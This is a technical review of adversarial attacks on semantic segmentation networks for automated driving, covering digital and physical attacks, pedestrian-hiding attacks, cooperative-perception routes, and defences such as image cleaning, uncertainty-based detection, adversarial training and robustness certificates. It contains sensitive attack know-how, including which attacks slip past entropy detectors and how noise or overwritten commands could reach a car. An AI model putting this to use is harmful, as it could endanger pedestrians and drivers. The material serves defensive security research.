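The networks trained with half of their images attacked lost a little accuracy on clean images and gained no measurable robustness. Halmosi and colleagues had to train the SegPGD networks themselves, because the originals weren't public. Earlier papers had also found adversarially trained networks to be vulnerable. Gu and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to near zero with 100 attack steps. On Pascal VOC, Croce and colleagues found that a DDC-AT network fell from 76.0% to 0.1% under perturbations of at most 2 grey levels.

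Weak tests are still common. Song and colleagues report that a PSPNet trained with SegPGD kept an mIoU of 15.9% on Cityscapes under 20 steps of PGD. The 0.01% in the table comes from another group's separately trained copy, but it suggests that much of this apparent robustness would disappear under a stronger attack. The same doubt applies to the networks Song and colleagues trained with EroSeg, which they tested with PGD and one other attack.

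The networks from Croce and colleagues held up better, but mainly on large objects. Halmosi and colleagues tested two of them. On Pascal VOC, the smaller one's mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8% under attack when computed the usual way, by pooling the pixels of all images. When they scored each image separately and averaged the scores, it fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. The earlier example of one near pedestrian and nine distant ones shows how the two methods can differ. If each pedestrian is in a separate image and only the near one is still segmented correctly after the attack, the pedestrian IoU is 82% with pooling but only 10% with averaging.

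The second figure better reflects how many people a car would fail to detect. Halmosi and colleagues didn't find this gap in their Cityscapes networks, so they haven't shown that robustly trained street-scene networks fail on small objects in the same way.

Even the ensembles can overstate robustness. Croce and colleagues point out that SEA relies entirely on gradients, so it could fail against a defence that hides them without making the network safer.

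### The loss of a single class

None of these scores shows whether an attacker could erase the pedestrians and leave the rest of the street intact. A mean of 20.3% over 19 classes, the best result in the table, could come from nearly perfect scores for road, sky, buildings and vegetation and zero for everything else. Per-class scores would reveal such a failure, but not whether the false mask looked plausible.

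The nearest-neighbour attack tests whether an attacker can hide one class while the background keeps its labels. Halmosi and colleagues mention attacks that delete elements of a scene, but they class these as special-purpose and include none among the ten attacks they test. The balanced loss in SEA gives pedestrians more weight, but it also tries to make the model mislabel every other class. A collapsed mask doesn't prove that an attacker could hide one class at the same budget, because that attack would also have to preserve the background labels.

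An attacker could still combine the two lines of work. APGD and the shrinking budget don't depend on a particular loss, so they should also work with a nearest-neighbour target mask. Maag and Fischer list uncertainty weighting for targeted attacks as future work. Until someone tests such a combination, the published success rates for hiding pedestrians are better read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

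## Can such an attack reach a vehicle on the road?

Both attacks alter a digital image after the camera has recorded it, rather than anything in the street, and they need control over nearly every colour value. Metzen and colleagues write that, for this reason, their method "does not directly allow an adversarial attack in the physical world." In 2017 they knew of no practical attack on an automated driving system. Their universal patterns remove one obstacle because they can be made before the car's camera sees the scene, as anything an attacker puts in the street must be. The researchers left the other obstacles to later work.

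An attacker therefore has to get into the car's data or find an object that does similar damage when the camera sees it.

### Getting into the data

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) assume that the attacker has already broken into the car's software. The attacker knows the network's weights and can alter the data that passes between the camera, the network and the steering control, but can't touch the hardware.

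Researchers ran FGSM and PGD inside small research cars driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. The network in these cars predicts a point on the road to steer towards, and doesn't segment the image. FGSM caused moderate steering errors and took little extra time. PGD caused substantial errors but noticeably slowed the car's software, because its gradient steps ran on the same small computer, which had only 33 milliseconds to process each image. A universal pattern would avoid most of this delay.

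But an attacker with this much access has simpler options. Nguyen and colleagues also overwrote the steering command after the network had produced it, which caused a large, steady error and took almost no computation. In a car that uses segmentation, the same attacker could delete the pedestrians from the finished mask without adding noise to the image or computing gradients.

Adding noise makes more sense for an attacker who can alter the image but nothing later in the pipeline. It could also help an attacker hide the break-in. If investigators rerun the network on a stored image that contains the noise, they get the same false mask, whereas an overwritten mask wouldn't match the network's output.

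Bär and colleagues also describe cooperative perception as a loophole through which adversarial examples could reach other vehicles in radio range, but they don't test it. In cooperative perception, vehicles exchange information, which can include camera, lidar and radar data, with one another and with servers by radio.

This route suits adversarial noise better, because the attacker supplies an image and needs no access to the receiving car's software. Several conditions still have to hold:

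- The cars exchange camera images. If they exchange only lists of detected objects, the attacker can simply leave the pedestrian off the list.
- The receiving car runs its own segmentation network on these images.
- The receiving car trusts the sender.
- The attacker has the weights of that network, or of one similar enough for the noise to transfer.

Even then, the receiving car has its own cameras. The attack would be most dangerous where those cameras can't see, for example if a child is standing behind a parked van and only the other vehicle has a clear view.

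### Printing the noise and photographing it

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial noise still works when photographed. They printed clean and attacked ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and cropped the pictures automatically. They held the phone roughly straight in front of the page under normal indoor light, without precisely controlling the angle or distance. Then they gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, the classifier they had computed the noise for.

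Their main measure is the destruction rate. It starts from the images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, and gives the share of them that it classified correctly again after printing and photographing. Each row below comes from 102 randomly chosen images, with ε = 16:

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photos of attacked images | Accuracy on photos of clean images | Destruction rate |
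|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Untargeted, iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the digital files but the weakest on the photographs, while FGSM lost almost none of its effect overall. The least-likely-class attack's destruction rate was even higher at smaller budgets, at 86.3% for ε = 8 and 90.3% for ε = 4. The attack had practically stopped working at ε = 4, where the network classified 75.8% of the photographed attacked images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the clean ones.

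This is partly because a camera blurs fine detail. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 grey levels. If the camera's pixel grid lands half a pixel to the side, each new pixel averages two neighbours and the changes cancel. If the attack had raised all four by 8, the average change would still be +8. Kurakin and colleagues believe iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a camera is more likely to destroy.

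Each step of an iterative attack also starts from the image that the previous step produced, so a later change may work only if the earlier ones are still in place. Printing and photographing alter all of them slightly. FGSM computes its changes from a single gradient and moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so more of its effect probably survives.

A second test supports this account. Kurakin and colleagues selected images on which each attack had succeeded and the network gave its predicted class a confidence of at least 0.8. At ε = 16, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for FGSM but rose from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. Iterative attacks apparently reach such high confidence by fitting their changes to one another even more closely.

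Kurakin and colleagues then used a computer to apply distortions, one at a time, to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and the untargeted iterative attack, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class attack. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more of the examples from the iterative attacks, up to 80–90%. The effect of compression also matters for shared camera data, which vehicles would probably have to compress before sending.

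The nearest-neighbour attack uses the same iterative update, so its noise is probably just as fragile. A partial failure would also matter more, because it could damage the background and make the mask look suspicious. However, Kurakin and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They also did not try to make the noise survive the camera, so an attack designed to do that could work better.

They also printed the entire image, so the noise covered everything the network saw. An attacker in traffic can't print noise over the sky, the road and moving pedestrians. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous driving scenarios, therefore considers pixel-by-pixel noise infeasible as a physical attack. It divides physical attacks into patches and camouflage. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that noise computed for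 one image stops working when the angle or light changes.

### Posters and billboards

A patch is a printed pattern that covers only part of the scene but can have any colours, so it doesn't have to be faint. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches on Cityscapes images, then in a driving simulator, then on a real street. All their patches were untargeted and meant to cause as many wrong labels as possible outside the patch, so they resemble the least-likely-class attack more than the nearest-neighbour attack.

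On Cityscapes, the researchers inserted the patches digitally. One type always appeared in the same place during optimisation. The other, robust type had to work at varying sizes and positions and with added noise. The table shows the mIoU with the largest patch, 300 × 600 pixels, which covers 8.6% of the image:

| Network | No patch | Random pattern | Robust patch | Fixed-position patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
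| ICNet | 78% | 60% | 38% | 28% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 54% | 19% | 5% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 65% | 45% | 9% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 67% | 1% | 0% |

The random pattern shows how much damage comes from covering part of the scene with something strange. PSPNet, which pools features over the whole frame, failed almost completely with either optimised patch.

The patches had much less effect in the CARLA simulator. Nesti and colleagues placed them on virtual billboards of 3.75 × 7.5 metres at three locations and tested the three real-time networks. On Cityscapes, a fixed-position patch of 150 × 300 pixels had lowered the mIoU of these networks by 16 to 24 percentage points more than a random pattern did. On the billboards, the difference was at most 2 points. A patch optimised for one position worked poorly when the car's camera captured it from many distances and angles.

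Patches tailored to the geometry of each billboard were more effective. They lowered mIoU by 13 points for BiSeNet at one location and for DDRNet at another, but by only 2 to 6 points in the other seven combinations of network and location. A small drop in mIoU doesn't rule out a dangerous error, because losing a whole class lowers it by only about 5 points. But in most of these tests, the errors stayed close to the billboard.

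For the street test, Nesti and colleagues recorded 1,000 images with a dashboard camera in their own city, optimised a robust patch for ICNet and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. The poster changed the labels in a considerable area around it, while a random poster did not. Distant parts of the scene kept their labels, and the effect weakened as the poster moved away from the camera. They conclude that such attacks on segmentation have questionable practical relevance.

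That conclusion rests on a small real-world test, with one type of poster and one network. The poster had one fourteenth the area of the simulated billboards. At 20 metres, it would cover about 110 × 220 pixels in an image from a camera with a 50-degree horizontal view and Cityscapes resolution. That is roughly half the area of the smallest patch in the Cityscapes tests. A billboard at the same distance would cover more pixels than the largest patch. Nesti and colleagues did so little outdoor testing because large rigid prints are expensive, the weather changes, and it is hard to find a street corner without traffic where the network also works well.

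### Noise in one place, errors in another

An attacker usually can't put a patch on a pedestrian, so to hide one, the attacker would prefer an object that changes labels elsewhere in the image. Nakka and Salzmann (2020) studied such attacks in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They allowed noise only on the static background, such as roads and buildings, and tried to give moving objects the label of the nearest background class. This is the target of the nearest-neighbour attack, applied to all moving classes at once.

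The experiments used 150 half-size Cityscapes images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. With a perturbation budget of about 2.5 grey levels, the attack gave 85% of the targeted pixels the intended label on PSPNet and 29% on FCN. In most experiments, more than 98% of the labels outside the targeted area stayed the same.

Next they kept the noise a minimum distance away from every moving object. The table gives the share of targeted pixels that took the intended label. The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so 90% is the highest possible value:

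| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

PSANet connects every position in the image with every other, and DANet also combines information from distant positions. FCN uses information from a more limited area, so distant noise has little influence on its output. All these networks except DRN have the same ResNet base, so the wider context probably accounts for the difference.

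Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but in their results sensitivity follows a network's use of context more closely than its accuracy. DANet and DRN were both much easier to attack than FCN, although their clean mIoUs were 67% and 64%, compared with FCN's 66%.

The noise can also be concentrated in a few places. When Nakka and Salzmann restricted it to the most sensitive 5% of the background, they still relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels on PSANet and 21% on PSPNet, but only 1% on FCN. They infer that a small sticker on a static object could make moving objects disappear from the network's output.

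The noise was not tested as a sticker, and there is good reason to doubt it would work as one. It was computed separately for each image, as were the best places to put it. A sticker stays in one place and has to work throughout the vehicle's approach. The fixed-position patches from Nesti and colleagues lost nearly all their effect under those conditions.

The concentrated noise also reached 26 to 36 grey levels in a related test, so it wasn't faint. Nakka and Salzmann did optimise a single patch for all images, but it was untargeted, sat in the centre of the frame and could change colour values by up to 77 grey levels. When it covered 2.3% of the image area, it changed 60% of the labels on PSANet, 11% on PSPNet and 4% on FCN.

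Nesti and colleagues tested physical attacks only on real-time networks, and Nakka and Salzmann tested the networks that depend most on context only with digital noise. A well-designed billboard might do more harm to PSANet than the poster did to ICNet, but neither study tested this.

### From a wrong mask to a wrong manoeuvre

A false segmentation mask matters only if the car acts on it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* describes segmentation as a critical task and explains that vehicles can base decisions, such as avoiding pedestrians, on its labels.

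However, many research systems are no longer built around a segmentation mask. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, list nine open-source driving agents from a public CARLA competition. Each agent is a complete program that turns sensor data into driving commands. The main networks in all nine output either waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, or steering, throttle and brake commands. An attacker would have to target those outputs rather than aim for a false mask. None of this shows how much production cars in 2026 rely on a segmentation mask from the camera.

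If a car relies on the segmentation mask, a ruined mask may make it brake for obstacles that don't exist or hand control back to the driver, which is dangerous on a motorway.

When an attack removes a pedestrian from the segmentation mask, the danger depends on how long the pedestrian stays missing. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops after about 21 metres. If the pedestrian reappears in the mask when the car is still 40 metres away, the attack does no harm. To cause a collision, the attack has to last until the car is too close to stop, and long enough for the tracker to drop the pedestrian.

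### What lidar and radar would change

Bär and colleagues show a research vehicle in which a central computer combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. Adversarial noise in the camera image does not change the lidar's distance measurements, so a person on the road still appears as an obstacle in the lidar data. Whether the car brakes depends on how the software combines the sensor data.

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians, independently of each other. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, it normally misses 0.25% of them. An attack that makes the camera miss every pedestrian raises this to 5%, twenty times the normal rate. If the car brakes only when both sensors report a pedestrian, it normally misses 9.75%, and the same attack makes it miss all of them. A designer might still require both sensors to agree, because this prevents needless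 braking when only one sensor reports something that isn't there.

Other designs fall in between, such as those that use the camera mask to label the lidar's measurements. In these, the pedestrian remains an obstacle but may carry the label of the pavement or a building. The car would probably still avoid hitting something directly in its path, but the software might not predict that a pedestrian at the kerb who is labelled as a building could step into the road.

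Bär and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, redundancy and fallback strategies, but they attacked only the camera network and didn't measure how much these measures would help.

### Tests of the whole driving system

All the experiments with the nearest-neighbour attack used recorded images. *AD$^2$* calls this open-loop evaluation and considers it insufficient. The network's output has no effect on the next image in an open-loop test, whereas in a closed-loop test the car acts on the output, which affects what its camera records next. An error that makes the car drift to one side can then grow, or the car can correct it when the view changes.

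Wong and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in CARLA against three complete agents. They placed printed-style patches in the virtual street to try to make the car stop or steer out of its lane. The attacker knew the network's weights but not the rest of the agent. Attacks that made the car stop often worked across agents. Steering attacks were harder because other parts of the software could override the network. For example, two of the agents discard the predicted waypoints and steer towards the next GPS target if the waypoints point too far away from it.

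These safeguards would do little if the attack hid a pedestrian. A GPS rule checks whether the car is following its route, and a car driving straight at someone it hasn't detected may still be doing so. The results on steering therefore don't apply to the nearest-neighbour attack.

Nguyen and colleagues cite two earlier studies that show how much the effect of an attack depends on the system. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the driving once tracking, planning and control were included. Sato and colleagues showed that patches on the road surface could make an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver had time to react. Neither study concerns segmentation, but together they show that the danger can't be judged from the network's error rate alone.

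An attacker may not need adversarial noise. Nguyen and colleagues also projected false lane markings onto the track in front of their small cars, and the cars followed the markings and steered far off course. This attack requires no gradient or access to the software, and the projection only has to look like a lane marking.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show the nearest-neighbour attack on a real vehicle, so it is unknown whether a car with several sensors, a tracker and a planner would fail to brake for a pedestrian whom the attack had removed from the camera's segmentation mask. *MetAdv* (2025) could support a more realistic test. It connects CARLA to physical vehicles, so that a real car can react to a simulated street, and includes ten physical attacks.

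## Which defences and detectors work against these attacks?

Researchers have tried four ways to protect segmentation networks: cleaning the camera image before the network receives it, flagging images that seem attacked, training the network on attacked images, and proving that small changes to an image can't alter the network's labels. Cleaning and flagging work with an existing network, while the other two require retraining it or designing a new one.

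### Cleaning the image

Bär and colleagues tested two cleaning methods, non-local means and image quilting, on the pedestrian and car images they had attacked with the nearest-neighbour method.

Non-local means replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar:

$$x_i^{\text{NLM}} = \sum_{j} w_{i,j}\, x_j, \qquad w_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\alpha_i} \exp\Big(-\frac{d(i,j)^2}{h^2}\Big)$$

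Here d(i, j) is the difference between the small patches around pixels i and j, h sets the strength of the filter, and α_i makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose an attack has raised an asphalt pixel from 100 to 108, and the filter compares it with three other pixels. Two are asphalt pixels with values of 92 and 97, and their patches are similar enough to the attacked pixel's patch for d²/h² to be 0.5. The third is on a white lane marking and has a value of 200 and a d²/h² of 9. Before the division by α, the attacked pixel has a weight of 1, the two asphalt pixels 0.61 each and the marking pixel 0.0001. The weighted average is 101, close to the original 100, while a plain average of the four would be 124. The filter therefore removes noise that varies between similar pixels without blurring the edge of the marking.

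Comparing every pixel in a full-size Cityscapes frame with every other would require about 4.4 trillion weights. Bär and colleagues reduced this to 170 million by searching only a 9 × 9 pixel window around each pixel. They compared patches of 7 × 7 pixels and set h to 2.15 times the estimated noise in the image.

Image quilting replaces each small patch of an image with the most similar patch from a collection of clean ones. Bär and colleagues collected one million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from the Cityscapes training images. The cleaned image contains none of the attacker's pixel values, so the noise can affect the result only by changing which clean patch is the closest match.

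A larger collection gives better matches but takes longer to search. A full-size frame holds about 84,000 non-overlapping patches of this size. Checking each against a million candidates would take 84 billion comparisons, so a car would need a fast approximate search.

Against the nearest-neighbour attack, image quilting restored the original mask better than non-local means, and combining the two worked best. This held for the two example images and for average mIoU over the Cityscapes validation set. Against Fast Feature Fool, which computes universal noise without using any images, non-local means did better on average than quilting, and the combination was again best. Bär and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively, so better ones may exist.

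The average mIoU is weak evidence that a method recovered the pedestrians, because a single class has little effect on it. The example images are more direct evidence, but there are only two. Counting the pedestrian pixels each method recovered would answer the question.

### When the attacker knows about the cleaning

Bär and colleagues computed their noise for ICNet alone and added the cleaning afterwards, but a real attacker might know about the cleaning and prepare for it.

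Arnab and colleagues tested both situations with simpler image changes. They used the version of DeepLab that processes three image sizes, the iterative least-likely-class attack and the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC. Before the network received an image, they did one of the following, with a strength chosen at random each time:

- compressed it as a JPEG, at a quality between 50% and 100%
- blurred it slightly
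- shifted its colours pixel by pixel
- converted it to greyscale.

All four defences helped against an attacker who hadn't expected them, and compression and blur helped most. They changed the score on clean images by about 2% at most. Arnab and colleagues conclude that JPEG compression has no special ability to remove adversarial noise. Many kinds of image change affect a network's output, and noise fitted to one version of an image works less well on another.

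However, most of the benefit disappeared when the attack took the change to the image into account. Compression and blur still helped slightly, but the colour shifts and greyscale conversion did not. Neither the randomness nor JPEG compression's lack of a usable gradient protected the network.

A carmaker could gain some protection by keeping its cleaning method secret, because noise designed for one image transformation often worked poorly against another. But Arnab and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Secrecy is also difficult to maintain in cars, since anyone can buy one and study its software.

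Image quilting has no usable gradient either, because it makes a discrete choice between patches. Bär and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have got round several defences of this type, but did not attack their own combination in this way. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning.

### Detecting attacks from the network's uncertainty

A detector only has to warn the car that the mask is unreliable, so that the car can slow down or rely on other sensors. It doesn't have to restore the mask.

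Maag and colleagues base their detector on how uncertain the network is at each pixel. Their main measure is the entropy of the class probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\ln N} \sum_{s} P(s \mid i, x)\, \ln P(s \mid i, x)$$

With three classes, it takes these values:

| P(road) | P(pavement) | P(person) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
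| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The label is road in the first three rows, but the entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.86. Entropy is often high where an attack has changed the labels. The confidence cut-off that Metzen and colleagues added to the nearest-neighbour attack may contribute to this, because the attack stops optimising a pixel's prediction once its target label reaches a probability of 0.75.

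For each image, the detector averages three measures over all pixels: the entropy, the total probability of the classes that the network didn't choose, and the gap in probability between the two most probable classes. It also averages the probability of each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, which gives 22 numbers per image. A small classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the image is clean, and the detector raises an alarm if the estimate is below a threshold.

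Maag and colleagues compared several such classifiers. The simplest only checks whether the mean entropy is too high. Two others learn what clean images look like and flag anything unusual. A logistic regression model learns from clean images and from images attacked with the one-step least-likely-class method at ε = 2, and a small neural network learns from the full entropy maps of the same images. None of the classifiers was trained on the other attacks in the test, because a defender can't know which attack to expect.

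Maag and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 89.36% across all attacks and five networks. For DeepLabv3+, they also report the AuROC, the probability that the detector rates a random clean image as cleaner than a random attacked one (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). It was between 80% and 100% for the attacks that delete a class. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* reports a best accuracy of 96.89% against the nearest-neighbour attack on DeepLabv3+.

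These rates are surprisingly high for an attack on such a small part of the image. Even if the entropy rose from 0 to 1 at every pixel of a 500-pixel pedestrian, the mean over a half-size frame would rise by only 0.001. The averaged features must therefore respond mostly to the attack's effect on the background. In the 2023 study, the nearest-neighbour attack probably damaged much of the background, as its pixel success rate of about 15% suggests. Noise computed for a single image at ε = 10 can leave the background almost intact, which might make the attack much harder to detect, but neither study tested this.

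Both studies found least-likely-class attacks easier to detect than untargeted ones, probably because pushing pixels towards the least probable class disturbs the predicted probabilities more. The detectors did poorly against untargeted iterative attacks, although these did heavy damage. These attacks often made the network give large areas the same wrong label with high confidence, so the entropy stayed low, as in the first row of the table. An attacker who only wants to ruin the mask can therefore use an untargeted iterative attack, which does much of the same damage and is harder to detect.

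Detection was also less reliable on the two transformer networks, SETR and SegFormer, because the attacks changed fewer of the labels they predicted and so left fewer traces. The classifiers trained on attacked images, especially the logistic regression model, clearly did best on these networks. On DDRNet, a convolutional network, the classifiers trained only on clean images did better. A carmaker would therefore have to test which classifier works best on its own network.

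### What the detection rates would mean in a car

The 89.36% is the highest accuracy that Maag and colleagues got from the 40 thresholds they tried. A car manufacturer has to fix the threshold beforehand, without knowing the attack, so the accuracy on the road would probably be lower.

False alarms are an even larger problem. Maag and colleagues also measured how many attacks the detector finds when it is allowed to flag 5% of clean images, a setting they chose for its relevance to safety. A camera recording 20 frames per second produces 72,000 frames an hour, so a 5% rate means 3,600 false alarms. Even if the detector flagged all 40 frames of a two-second attack, about 99% of that hour's alarms would be false.

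Reacting only after several alarms in a row would remove many isolated false alarms. But consecutive frames look alike, so a confusing street would tend to trigger several false alarms in a row. Both studies used single images from Cityscapes, so they can't show how long such runs would last.

Maag and colleagues give the attacker full access to the segmentation network but assume that the detector stays private. An attacker who knew the detector could look for noise that changes the labels while keeping the uncertainty low. The successful untargeted attacks already show that a badly wrong mask can have low entropy. Neither study tried an attack designed to evade the detector, so it is unknown how well the detector would withstand one.

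### Checking whether several outputs agree

The spatial consistency check that Xiao and colleagues published in 2018 tests for attacks by cutting random, overlapping patches out of the image, running the network on each and comparing the results where the patches overlap. On a clean image, the network should label a shared pixel much the same way in both patches. Adversarial noise relies partly on the surrounding image, so its effect can differ between patches.

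This requires several runs of the network. Ten patches, each half the width and half the height of the image, together contain two and a half times as many pixels as the image. The uncertainty detector needs only the output the network already produces.

According to Maag and Fischer, Xiao and colleagues tested their check only on attacks that make the network output the mask of another image. Such an attack changes labels all over the frame, so almost any pair of overlapping patches can expose it. The nearest-neighbour attack keeps most labels, so disagreement between patches would appear mainly where it has hidden a person. The check could miss a distant pedestrian, who covers a tiny part of the frame, unless it placed overlapping patches there.

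Other detectors compare different outputs for the same image. Klingner and colleagues use a network that performs several tasks and check whether the results are consistent. Before their study of ICNet, Bär and colleagues proposed running a second network that keeps adapting so that it differs from the first. Halmosi and colleagues consider such detectors useful in practice but not a hard defence, because an attacker can compute noise that misleads several tasks or networks at once.

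### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training tries to make the network itself more robust. During training, an attack computes noise for the current version of the network, and the training program then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Song and colleagues write the aim as:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( J_\theta(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \max_{\|r_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x_i + r_i, y_i) \Big)$$

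Here θ stands for the weights, N for the number of training images and λ for the importance of the attacked images relative to the clean ones. The inner maximum corresponds to the worst noise within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly, so training uses the noise an attack finds in a few steps. If the attack is weak, the network learns to resist only weak noise. Kurakin and colleagues found that training image classifiers on one-step attacks made them resist those attacks but left them as vulnerable to iterative ones as before.

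Training against stronger attacks takes more computation. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image for each update. A three-step attack adds three more of each, so training on attacked images takes about four times as much computation, and a seven-step attack raises this to eight times.

Most segmentation networks start from an image classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues reduce the computation needed for training by starting instead from a published classifier that other researchers have already made robust with one- or two-step attacks. Their networks had the highest pixel accuracy under attack of all those that Halmosi and colleagues compared. However, those tests used Pascal VOC, and they also showed that the networks protect large objects better than small ones.

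On Cityscapes, robustness has cost a great deal of accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues report the following scores for DeepLabv3, each before and after the worst of ten attacks at ε = 8:

| Training images | Pixel accuracy, clean / attacked | mIoU, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 93.1% / 0.0% | 67.0% / 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half attacked | 91.8% / 0.0% | 59.9% / 0.0% |
| PGD, all attacked | 84.7% / 48.4% | 34.8% / 15.7% |
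| SegPGD, all attacked | 84.0% / 68.8% | 33.3% / 20.7% |

Training only on SegPGD images lowered pixel accuracy on clean images by 9 percentage points but halved the mIoU. Pixel accuracy depends mostly on road, buildings and sky, so much of the loss must fall on classes that cover few pixels, which may well include people. If so, this training would partly protect a car against an attack that may never happen, but make its network miss more pedestrians in normal driving.

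The half-attacked networks avoided most of this loss of accuracy but gained no real robustness. Halmosi and colleagues had suspected this because image classifiers are known to lose accuracy as they become more robust.

### Newer results with EroSeg

EroSeg, the attack that starts with uncertain pixels and spreads to confident ones, is meant mainly for adversarial training. Song and colleagues trained DeepLabv3 and PSPNet with it in 2026 and compared it with four other attacks. These are some of their mIoU scores for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes at ε = 8:

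| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 52.6% | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 53.4% | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 46.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

EroSeg gave better results than PGD on both clean and attacked images. With seven steps, networks trained with EroSeg averaged 34.0% mIoU over all the attacks, datasets and networks in the comparison. Song and colleagues contrast this with 31.5% for existing methods, which matches the average of the four rival methods. The best of these, RP-PGD, averaged 32.7%, so EroSeg leads it by only 1.3 percentage points.

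These networks would probably not hold up against stronger attacks. Doubling the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 lowered the best network's score from 33.1% to 25.4%, so 10 steps were too few for the attack to reach its full effect. The steps may also have been too small. Song and colleagues set α, the usual symbol for the step size, to 0.001. If α is the step size here, and if their test attacks used the same value, each step changed a colour value by about a quarter of a grey level, and 20 steps could cover only about 5 of the 8 grey levels in the budget.

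EroSeg's training objective also combines clean and attacked images, much like the half-attacked training that failed completely in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. The mixture and the attack differ, so the EroSeg networks might do better. Running the ten attacks on them would show whether they do.

None of these groups trained a network on nearest-neighbour noise or measured how many pedestrians an attacker could still hide. General robustness would help, because the nearest-neighbour attack can't hide a pedestrian pixel if no noise within the budget can make the network mislabel it. But the training loss is an average over all pixels, so a network can become much more robust on average and still miss a distant pedestrian.

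### Proving that a label can't change

A certificate can show, within limits, that a network is safe, which a failed attack cannot. It proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change a particular label, whatever method the attacker uses. Bär and colleagues recommend that carmakers focus on certification, and consider today's networks to some extent unsuitable for safety-critical use if input cleaning is the only protection.

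*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates from the network's design. It presents a version of DeepLabv3 in which every layer limits how much its output can change when its input changes. The product of these limits is the Lipschitz constant L of the whole network. If the image changes by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, the logits change by a distance of at most 0.1 × L.

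A pixel keeps its label as long as its highest logit stays above the second highest. The cheapest way to close a gap between them is to lower one and raise the other by half the gap each, which takes a change with a length of the gap divided by √2. The certified radius of pixel i is therefore:

$$R_i = \frac{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{second}}}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

With L = 1, a road logit of 0.5 and a pavement logit of 0.2, the radius is 0.3/1.41, or 0.21. Any image perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.21 leaves this pixel labelled as road.

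For a whole mask, the certificate limits how many pixel labels an attacker can change at once. Each changed label uses up part of the possible change in the output, and the squared radii of the changed pixels can add up to no more than the square of the perturbation's length. Suppose five correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the perturbation has a length of 0.13, which gives a limit of 0.0169. The two weakest pixels use 0.0064 + 0.0081 = 0.0145, and the third would add 0.0100, which exceeds the limit. The attacker might be able to change the label of any one of the three weakest pixels, but not all three together. At least three of the five labels stay correct, so the certified pixel accuracy is 60%.

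The calculation only requires sorting the pixels by radius, which is why it is fast. Massena and colleagues compare it with SegCertify, a method from 2021 that uses randomised smoothing. SegCertify runs the network on many copies of the image with random noise, counts how often each pixel gets each label and certifies the pixels with a clear enough majority. Its certificates have a small probability of being wrong, which was 0.1% in this comparison, and it gives no label to pixels without a clear majority. Massena and colleagues count those pixels as errors. The results on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels were:

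| Radius | Method | Network runs per image | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | about 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.5% |
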